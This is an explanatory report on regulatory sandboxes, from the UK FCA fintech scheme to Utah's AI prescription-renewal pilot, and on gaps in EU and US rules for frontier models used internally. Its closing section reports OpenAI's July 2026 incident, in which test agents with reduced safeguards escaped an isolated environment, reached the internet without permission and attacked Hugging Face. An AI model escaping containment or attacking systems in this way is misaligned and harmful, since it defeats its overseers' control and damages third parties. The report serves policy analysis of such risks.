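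These figures show that firms found the sandbox useful, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have found investors anyway. The FCA had weaker evidence on customer protection. It reported that every test followed its standard safeguards, that it designed extra ones for some tests, and that one firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. It did not report how many customers complained or lost money.

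The FCA learned some things from the sandbox that it might otherwise have missed. It saw banks refuse accounts to whole categories of sandbox firms and apply their own criteria inconsistently. It also saw how fees, delays and changes in the value of digital currencies could reduce the benefit of a cheap money transfer. One firm completed all its transfers from pounds to South African rand within an hour, at rates 5 to 50 percent better than the best alternative. That is a real benefit, but the FCA did not identify the firm or say how many transfers it made.

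### Why sandbox firms raised more capital

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied investment much more carefully, using data on money raised by British financial technology firms from 2014 to mid-2019. By then the FCA had admitted five groups totalling 118 firms. The FCA did not choose firms at random, so if sandbox firms raised more money than others, the reason could be that it had picked stronger firms. The study therefore compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later, since the FCA eventually accepted both.

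Firms raised about 15 percent more capital over the two years after they entered the sandbox, or about $700,000 per firm, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. The chance that a firm would raise money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 percent. The researchers got nearly the same result when they compared sandbox firms with outside firms of similar age, industry and location. A firm might still apply just as its prospects improve, but the researchers found that earlier and later entrants had similar funding trends before entry.

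Investors seem to have treated acceptance into the sandbox itself as a sign of quality. The effect on investment was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when many firms would still have been testing, and only the FCA was due to receive their final reports. A year after entry, the effect was small and no longer statistically significant. Cornelli and colleagues also found larger gains for small and young firms, about which investors know least, and smaller gains for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law and presumably needed less help with the rules.

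Hellmann and colleagues were less sure that the firms benefited. Participants did better than similar companies outside the sandbox, but no better after taking part than before, which suggests that the FCA picked stronger firms but did not make them stronger. But their fundraising comparison included only 38 sandbox firms and 38 others, so it could easily have missed a 15 percent gain. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the larger study, also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and had more patents.

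### Why nobody measured harm to customers

No comparable study shows whether sandbox products harmed customers or made the financial system less stable. In 2020, Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to evaluate either. Five years later, Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* still found almost no hard evidence that sandboxes had improved public welfare.

The sandbox's purpose explains much of this gap. The FCA wanted to get products to market faster, help firms find finance, have more products tested and build in customer protections. It measured the first three by how firms fared and the fourth by whether safeguards were in place, so it did not count what happened to customers even under the fourth goal.

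Practical reasons mattered too. Commercial databases record who invests in start-ups, but no similar database records which customers lost money because of a new app. Financial harm can also be slow to appear, and a six-month test can't show whether a pension product will leave people poorer in 20 years. Evidence of these harms is uncollected, so publishing the firms' final reports would recover only part of it.

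### Volunteers and cheerleaders

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues that regulators learn less from sandboxes than supporters of sandboxes assume. Firms choose whether to apply, and they have no reason to seek an exemption if they designed their product to comply with existing law or claim the law doesn't cover them. The regulator then selects from the applicants, often without clear criteria. Its findings may be accurate for the selected firms but a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

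Allen also worries that a regulator will become a "cheerleader" for a firm it admits, because it has chosen the firm, put staff time into it and perhaps advertised the sandbox as a success. The regulator also gets most of its information about the technology from the firm and may gradually adopt the firm's view of the risks. It may then not want to tell other regulators about the firm's problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators failed to discuss risks that crossed their boundaries, with serious consequences.

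The argument about volunteers is convincing, although it matters less when the regulator only wants to know whether one product is ready for sale. The argument about withholding is more speculative, because it rests on regulators' incentives and not on a known case of a regulator hiding a bad sandbox result. Such a case would be hard to discover, though, if only the regulator had a full account of the test.

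Allen proposes that regulators instead give firms guidance without relaxing any rules, as many already do through "innovation hubs". She cites a 2019 report for the United Nations and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which concluded that most of the questions raised in sandbox tests could be answered without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated what a sandbox would cost to develop and run.

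### Canadian crypto platforms that never quite left

Canada's securities regulators used sandboxes to decide how to supervise online platforms where people trade and store cryptoassets such as bitcoin. Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found that the regulators kept supervising platforms through individual waivers long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. At the time of writing, 19 platforms were operating this way.

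Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the biggest danger to customers, which was that a platform's managers would steal or lose their money, as the collapses of QuadrigaCX in Canada in 2019 and FTX in 2022 had shown. But the regulators tended to act on other risks only if these resembled something familiar from ordinary securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. A sandbox is supposed to reveal unfamiliar risks earlier.

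The terms of the waivers sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. They also didn't always show what the regulators would enforce. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value, although their public statements suggested that the terms prohibited it. An outsider who compared two platforms' safety records would therefore need to know which rules each platform had agreed to and which of those rules the regulators enforced.

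Allen thinks the regulators had trapped themselves. When the trial terms ran out, the platforms still could not comply with ordinary securities law, so the regulators had to close them or keep exempting them. By then, closing them would have hurt their customers and employees. A regulator can avoid some of this by deciding before the test what result would end it, much as drug researchers declare their main outcome before they enrol patients.

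### What defenders of sandboxes can say

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whose case for AI sandboxes Allen quotes at length, argues that legislation is too slow for a fast-moving technology and hard to change once passed. A sandbox lets a regulator find problems while few people are exposed to them, and adjust the terms quickly. The FCA's experience gives this some support. About a third of the firms that tested in its first round significantly changed their business model before launching more widely. Without a sandbox, some might have launched the original version or given up.

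Looking only at participants may also miss much of the benefit. Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. One possible reason is that competitors can copy what a regulator has already accepted. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which let the public buy shares in young companies, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. But the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were already growing quickly, so the sandbox may not have caused all the growth.

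The FCA could publish how many customers took part in a sandbox test, how many complained or lost money, and how often a safeguard was triggered, without revealing the firm's code or pricing.

### Do firms shop among sandboxes?

Regulators compete for firms. In 2015 the FCA justified its sandbox partly by the UK's need to remain Europe's leading centre for financial technology. Ahern (2021), in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, discusses the danger that EU countries will be left behind. Firms have a reason to respond, since a place in a sandbox can bring commercial advantages as well as permission to test. *The Sandbox Paradox* warns that relief for selected firms can privilege them over similar competitors.

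There is much less evidence that firms choose the most lenient sandbox. The FCA received applications from firms based in Canada, Singapore and the United States, but those firms may have wanted British customers rather than lenient rules. Arizona offered a sandbox when no federal one existed, and attracted only 14 firms in about five years, by Allen's count. It should have attracted more if American firms were eager to shop for lenient rules.

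A likely reason for the low demand is that a firm usually needs permission in each place where it has customers, and a successful test in Arizona doesn't oblige California or Britain to accept the result. Drug companies have more to gain from testing abroad because the FDA has rules for recognising foreign trials. Financial firms probably have more reason to shop around inside the EU, where a licence from one country often lets them serve the others. The warning that AI developers will seek out the EU's least stringent national sandbox is plausible for a similar reason, but it is still a prediction.

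The best-known attempt to run one test in several countries shows how hard it is to spare firms from choosing a jurisdiction. In October 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms to test under more than one regulator. Twenty-three regulators took part, and a firm had to meet the entry criteria of every regulator whose market it wanted to enter. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test. According to Allen, the network had not run another round by early 2025.

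Those numbers suggest that satisfying several regulators at once was too difficult for most firms. They don't show that the other 36 firms went looking for easier rules, since some may have had weak products and others may have decided that one country was enough. Common entry criteria would help firms satisfy several regulators, but would also prevent a country from advertising itself as more welcoming than its neighbours.

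### Complaint counts in Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, made a different choice about measurement when it opened a sandbox for legal services in August 2020. This was several years before the state waived rules for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The court admitted businesses with non-lawyer owners and let some of them use non-lawyers or software for work normally reserved for lawyers. Ford and Ashkenazy argue in *The Legal Innovation Sandbox* (2022) that sandboxes suit legal services better than financial technology, where the idea began.

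The court named three harms to clients that it wanted to detect: getting a wrong or unsuitable legal result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service. Participants had to report regularly on the services they provided and the complaints they received, and the office running the sandbox published totals for both. Outsiders could therefore calculate a complaint rate, which they can't do from the FCA's report on the first year of its sandbox.

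Complaints are still an imperfect measure, particularly in law, because a client who loses a right through bad advice may never find out. If only one harmed client in ten complains, a rate of one valid complaint per 1,000 services would mean that one service in 100 caused harm. The court also wanted to judge the risks against people's existing options, which for many meant having no lawyer. But ordinary law firms don't report how many services they provide, so outsiders had no comparable complaint rate for them.

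## Utah's waiver for an AI system that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system built by Doctronic, a New York company, renew prescriptions. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials called this the first American programme to give AI a legal role in such decisions. Utah waived some of its rules for the company and asked for monthly data in return. Outsiders can therefore learn more about this test than about most tests in financial sandboxes. But the published figures mostly show how often doctors agreed with the system, not what happened to patients.

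### What Utah waived

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions. The waiver is in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is titled a draft but was signed by the parties in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice or discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. It also exempted the system from a duty to keep medical records and provide patients with access to them. Doctronic promised to log every decision the system makes, so a reviewer should still be able to reconstruct those decisions.

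Privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, and patients can still sue. The system may renew only about 190 listed drugs, for up to 90 days at a time. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

A state can't waive federal law, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, though the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's system does. The executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

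### Why Doctronic chose Utah

Doctronic has been open about its jurisdiction shopping. It approached Utah, and in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and officials who were friendly to technology, interested in data and easy to work with. The company already had physicians in all 50 states, so it could have offered the service almost anywhere that allowed it.

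Although Utah was lenient in granting permission, it was not especially lenient about measurement. A company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to volunteer for monthly reports. But the state also had some stake in a good result. The Utah Department of Commerce's news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, said the effort "aims to demonstrate" that well-regulated AI can improve patients' use of medicines and reduce spending, whereas an experiment should test whether it can. The department later said it had no interest in any outcome except good policy. That may be sincere, but Allen's worry about regulators becoming cheerleaders applies here.

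### The three phases of physician review

A patient proves their identity, photographs a prescription label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in stages.

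| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Doctronic must measure how often physicians agree with the system, but its agreement with the state sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company it later allowed to renew some psychiatric medicines. Legion needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

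Accounts differ on what the pilot's threshold of 250 measures. The signed agreement refers to 250 patients, while Medical Economics and the blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) both describe a threshold of 250 for each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 cases before the whole list could move to phase two.

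A separate threshold for each group would be a much better test. Otherwise, most of the 250 patients might take blood-pressure pills, and the system could start renewing blood thinners by itself after physicians had reviewed only a few such renewals.

### What Doctronic reports and who can see it

Each month Doctronic must send the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

- the number of renewals its system accepted and denied
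- the number of those decisions that physicians reviewed, and how often they agreed
- information about users and their complaints, and trends that its own physicians noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of cases, without patients' identities

Doctronic must also report any harm that it learns an AI renewal has caused. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, it must give the state a final account of injuries, complaints and lawsuits.

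Utah's public-records law covers the Office, so anyone can request these reports, although the agreement says only that "certain records" may be open to the public. The Office treats Doctronic's application as a protected record, but it has posted the agreement, which includes the company's proposal and drug list, along with summaries of its data. The FCA published far less about any single firm in its sandbox.

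About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received two monthly reports and had adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement". Doctronic would concentrate on basic safety measures first and later add economic and public-health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients.

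Starting with safety is reasonable, and the agreement lets the Office change the company's duties in writing. But because of the delay, some evidence about the earliest patients may not have been collected. The Office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The first five months

In May Utah published results from the first five months. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. When they wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. Physicians thought 69 percent of the escalations were appropriate and the rest too cautious. Out of every 100 cases, that gives approximately:

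| The system's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | The first physician wanted more information, but the second agreed with the system | 4 |
| Renew | Neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample only as small, but later data give a rough upper limit. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state records obtained by journalists and summarised by Nonalgorithmic. If "completed" means roughly the same as "recommended", the 91 percent figure is based on a few hundred renewals at most. With 100 renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 95 percent, and with 1,000 the range would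 narrow to between 89 and 93 percent.

The May percentages probably describe the people for whom the process worked reasonably smoothly. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of the cases in the May results, but in the later data it completed at most about a quarter of requests. It may have become more cautious, but it is more likely that many requests never reached a medical decision. A patient might give up, fail the identity check or ask for a drug that isn't on the list.

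### What agreement between doctors measures

The 97 percent figure is inflated because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians each independently approved 91 percent of the system's recommendations, about 99 percent would have at least one approval, but only about 83 percent would have both. The 91 percent figure is therefore more informative, and it would fall well short of the target Utah set for Legion. The two companies' rates may not be directly comparable, though, since they cover different drugs and Utah may define agreement differently for each.

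In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful because physicians differ among themselves, so no system could match all of them. It suggests that the AI's decisions were within the ordinary range of medical opinion on the same information.

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* explains that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. But that information could be wrong or incomplete. The physicians held back on 9 percent of the recommended renewals because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, the system may recommend renewing the drug, the physician may approve it, and the case will count as a success.

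The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They had professional licences to protect and evidently questioned some renewals, so there is no reason to assume bad faith. But the agreement doesn't require them to reach their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and people often lean towards an answer they have seen. A better test would give outside physicians the same cases without the AI's answers, and give some of them the patients' full medical records.

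Doctronic's application relied on similar evidence. It cited a study, written partly by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care visits. That result may not transfer to prescription renewals, because urgent care mostly concerns new, short-term problems, while renewing a drug for a chronic illness depends on what has changed over months or years.

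### How much harm 250 patients could miss

If no harm occurred in 250 cases, the rule of three would rule out only harm rates above about 1.2 percent. If the system recommends renewals for 72 percent of those patients, only 180 cases provide evidence about its approvals, and the limit rises to about 1.7 percent. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were harmed, the harm rate could still be as high as about one in 400.

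These limits are high for a routine service. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such harm among the first 250 would be 78 percent. Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back quickly for second and third prescriptions. Those renewals add some evidence, but less than the same number of new patients would, because one person's renewals are not independent of each other.

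The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice the harm. A patient who suffers a bleed two months after a renewal will probably go to a hospital, and nobody there has to tell Doctronic or the state. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to contact patients afterwards or check hospital records. By the time of the status update, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, which is mildly reassuring but may also be due to the lack of follow-up. Physicians were approving every renewal at that stage, so a clean record would depend on their judgement as well as the AI's performance.

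That protection shrinks in phase three. If the system then renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and physicians would still find 3 percent of them inappropriate, a sample of 5 to 10 percent would catch only one to three of the 30 doubtful renewals. Not all of the 30 would be dangerous. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the disagreements in its early data, and rated them as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. But the monthly sample would probably miss a rare, serious mistake.

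According to the status update, outside security testers found that the system was potentially vulnerable to deliberate misuse. Even a large number of physicians reviewing ordinary renewals would rarely find such weaknesses. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that the system could not dispense controlled substances without authorisation.

Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its escalations overcautious. The change might well help patients, but the first five months' results would then come from an earlier, more cautious version.

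### The medical board's objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient's dose may need to change or the drug may no longer work.

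The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that licensed physicians were still approving every renewal. They promised that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before phase two. This addressed the immediate concern about patients, but not the board's objection to what would happen once physicians stopped approving renewals in advance.

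Two weeks later the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a more detailed defence. It argued that the fair comparison is with how people actually get renewals. Busy clinics often approve them with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without a prescriber's permission. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For some of them, the alternative to Doctronic may be going without the medicine, which can be more dangerous than an imperfect review.

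This is a good argument for testing the system, but the Office acknowledged that missing medical records matter most in long-term illness, and that nobody knew how Doctronic's users differed from other patients. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record why people declined. Requiring this would have made renewals better informed, but might have excluded the patients with the most to gain.

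The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, and Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file. The same memo had defended the drug list partly because it excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the original list was apparently less cautious than the state had believed. The proposed changes followed criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, and doctors who read the list found a problem that had not shown up in the agreement rates.

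Another problem was Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted both provisions removed for the pilot. Such terms are unfair to patients and could suppress evidence, since a person who thinks a claim is hopeless has less reason to report an injury. The state later told the board that improvements to the pilot included clearer liability terms, the removal of one drug and outside checks of the reported data.

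### The pilot in late 2026

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. The original 12-month agreement ran out in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running on December 1, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the agreement allows, of up to a year. An independent review was under way by the summer, but in November Nonalgorithmic still attributed the 97 percent agreement rate and the claim of no adverse events to the company alone.

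Utah expanded the programme in October by approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. The new services include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The state also brought in outside evaluators, Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. If the evaluators can choose their own cases and publish their findings, they could correct a major weakness of the Doctronic results.

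On November 24 the Office published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. It defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician judging the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, doesn't count. By that definition, phases two and three of Doctronic's pilot have no meaningful review. The draft would still permit such systems, but only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

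### AI sandboxes in Texas, Washington and Europe

Other governments offer AI companies similar relief. Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the states with sandboxes, and notes that Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a federal one, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other member states. The schemes differ in which rules they let a company ignore and in how much the public can learn.

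| Scheme | What it can set aside | What the authorities receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State rules named in an agreement | Monthly reports, in Doctronic's case | Agreements, summaries and some records on request |
| Texas | State licences and other state rules, but not the prohibitions in the state's own AI law | Quarterly reports on performance, risks and feedback | The state's annual report to legislators, but not trade secrets |
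| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations, for up to ten years | Prompt reports of harmful incidents | Notices to consumers and reports to Congress |
| EU national sandboxes | Fines under the AI Act, if the company follows the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith | A record of the test and an exit report | Annual reports from national authorities, but exit reports only if the company and the authority both agree |

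Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act created a scheme that lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months. Reports under the scheme include consumer feedback, which may reveal problems that a company's own measurements miss. But a summary for legislators may combine many systems, and an average across a prescribing tool and a tax assistant would be little help in judging either.

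The SANDBOX Act would matter more to a company like Doctronic because it could offer relief from federal regulations, which no state can waive. A ten-year waiver would be long enough to study slow harms, if the government required companies to follow their users, but also long enough for a company to build a large business. Canada's regulators found it hard to close crypto platforms that had done so, and an AI service with millions of patients would be even harder to close.

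The EU's sandboxes are less lenient than the name suggests, because a company must still comply with the AI Act and pay for any damage it causes. It gets advice, protection from fines and an exit report that it can use as evidence of compliance. Officials elsewhere in the EU must consider that report favourably when they assess the product.

Companies have a reason to shop for lenient jurisdictions when a test in one place is recognized in others. The EU's AI Act aims for participation in one country's sandbox to have the same legal effect throughout the EU. Doctronic has no such advantage in the United States. It was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Neither state has to accept Utah's results. An AI company in Europe may need only one successful test, so it has more to gain from finding the most lenient country.

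Deirdre Ahern, the legal scholar who warned of "sandbox arbitrage", expects companies to engage in it. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring the European Commission to set common rules for admission, supervision and exit. These should help, but national authorities will still differ in their staff, expertise and eagerness to attract companies. Doctronic said it chose Utah partly because of its officials' attitude, which common rules can't standardise. A regulator in another EU country could make up for a lax supervisor by examining the test itself, but only if the exit report includes the number of cases, who judged them and what happened to the people involved.

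## Frontier models tested inside companies and the EU research exemption

For a frontier developer, the lenient venue may be its own premises. It can use its own machines and staff to test whether its newest model can break into computers, without a waiver like the one Doctronic needed before its AI system could renew a prescription. Such tests can go badly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had broken into another company's systems.

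### Warnings that developers will move abroad

The more familiar worry is that strict rules will drive AI developers to other countries. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" to places with fewer restrictions, but it names no developer that has done so.

Companies have encouraged the fear that strict rules drive AI business elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if its regulations proved too strict. OpenAI was threatening to withdraw from a market, not planning to test models under laxer rules, and in late 2026 it was still answering the European Commission's questions. Abiri, a law professor, thinks the general fear is mistaken, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and investment tends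 to flow towards regulated markets.

None of this documents a frontier developer moving its evaluations abroad for laxer rules. A company document listed Arizona's regulations among Uber's reasons for testing there, and Doctronic's founders explained their choice of Utah in interviews. The warnings about frontier AI, by contrast, are based on incentives and threats.

The incentive is also weaker than it looks. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, as saying that a US address doesn't put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach. Most of the companies concerned are already outside Europe, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law to escape.

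Location could matter more for a model that a company never sells. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The EU's rules may cover internal use, but probably only within the EU. A company could therefore avoid both sets of rules for an unreleased model by choosing which of its offices may use it, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

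### Why the law starts at release

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the lenient rules for the development stage to ordinary product law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale. This is sensible for most software. Developers discard many experimental models, and a full safety report on each would waste effort on systems that never leave a test computer.

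The assumption works badly for internal deployment, because the version of a model that employees use can be more dangerous than the version on sale. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental software or start training other models. Anthropic's chief executive has said Claude plays a very active part in designing its own successor. Such a model is both a research tool and a working product, so it is hard to say when development ended.

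Releasing a model also produces evidence that no law requires. Customers complain, researchers run their own tests, and competitors look for weaknesses. Internal deployment produces almost none of this, so officials mostly know only what the company tells them. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send the FDA their trial plans before testing an unapproved drug on Americans.

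### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act has two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but it explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions.

MLex (2026) reports that the hacking incidents left lawmakers and lawyers divided over how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test. A developer can argue that it was running a laboratory test, which the Act exempts, and never chose to test anything in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating outside the laboratory. Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the law better, although the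 developer's is closer to the ordinary meaning of "testing".

A separate dispute is whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper set out the argument that it can:

1. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use.
2. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, says that a developer who builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
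3. An internal model usually needs tools, access rights and connections to other software to be useful, which makes it part of a system.

On this reading, the Act covers most models that employees rely on for their work. The exemption in Article 2(8) wouldn't apply, because it covers only what happens before a system goes into service. The one in Article 2(6) wouldn't apply either, because using AI to speed up commercial model development isn't purely scientific research.

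Another part of Recital 97 weakens this argument. It says the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A coding model that builds the next commercial product may well be essential to that product. A model that has only taken tests probably isn't essential to any product, and its developer could also argue that it never put the model into service.

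The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such incidents.

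The EU may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's first statement described only the other model as unreleased, so Sol was presumably already on the market. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess a model's risks throughout its life. A company therefore can't easily argue that the Act doesn't cover tests it runs on a model after release.

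### What companies must report in Europe, California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act use nearly identical wording in many places. The table follows Kwon and Casper's comparison of the laws as of January 2026 and adds the Code of Practice's terms on publication.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
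|---|---|---|---|
| When a company owes a full report on a model | When it places the model on the market | When it makes a new model available to third parties | As in California |
| Internal use | Disputed | The company must review its risk assessment before "extensive" use | As in California, for models with a link to New York |
| What officials receive in confidence | A general safety framework, a detailed report on each marketed model, and reports of serious incidents at any stage | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
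| What the company publishes | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | Its safety framework and a report on each released model | As in California |
| Whether officials receive detailed test results | Yes for marketed models, but not routinely for internal ones | No, only summaries | No, only summaries |

Both states therefore address internal deployment more clearly than the EU does, but they ask for less detail. Neither defines "extensive" use or gives officials an independent way to check a company's summary. A developer could truthfully report finding a low risk after a brief, undemanding test. Without knowing the number of trials, the prompts and the safeguards in place, an official could not distinguish that finding from one based on months of work.

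Internal models also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to more of the company's software each week. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. EU signatories have to reassess a model when its abilities change materially. This is better than waiting for a scheduled date, but the signatories also decide which changes are material.

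Officials can sometimes demand more if they know what to ask for. New York requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and the model itself, but the department would have difficulty requesting a model the company had never mentioned. Employees may be the only other source of information about such models. California's law protects some whistleblowers, and the EU has opened a confidential reporting tool, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

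The main change since January is that the EU can now enforce its rules. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines. OpenAI disclosed its incident 12 days before these powers took effect.

### Who knew what in the July 2026 incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and placed them in an environment it believed was isolated. Groups of AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

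| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicated with each other and reached the internet without permission | One internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents had caused an outage | Security staff, whose leaders didn't know about the agents' communication |
| July 8–13 | Agents prepared and carried out the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
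| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | OpenAI still did not know |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

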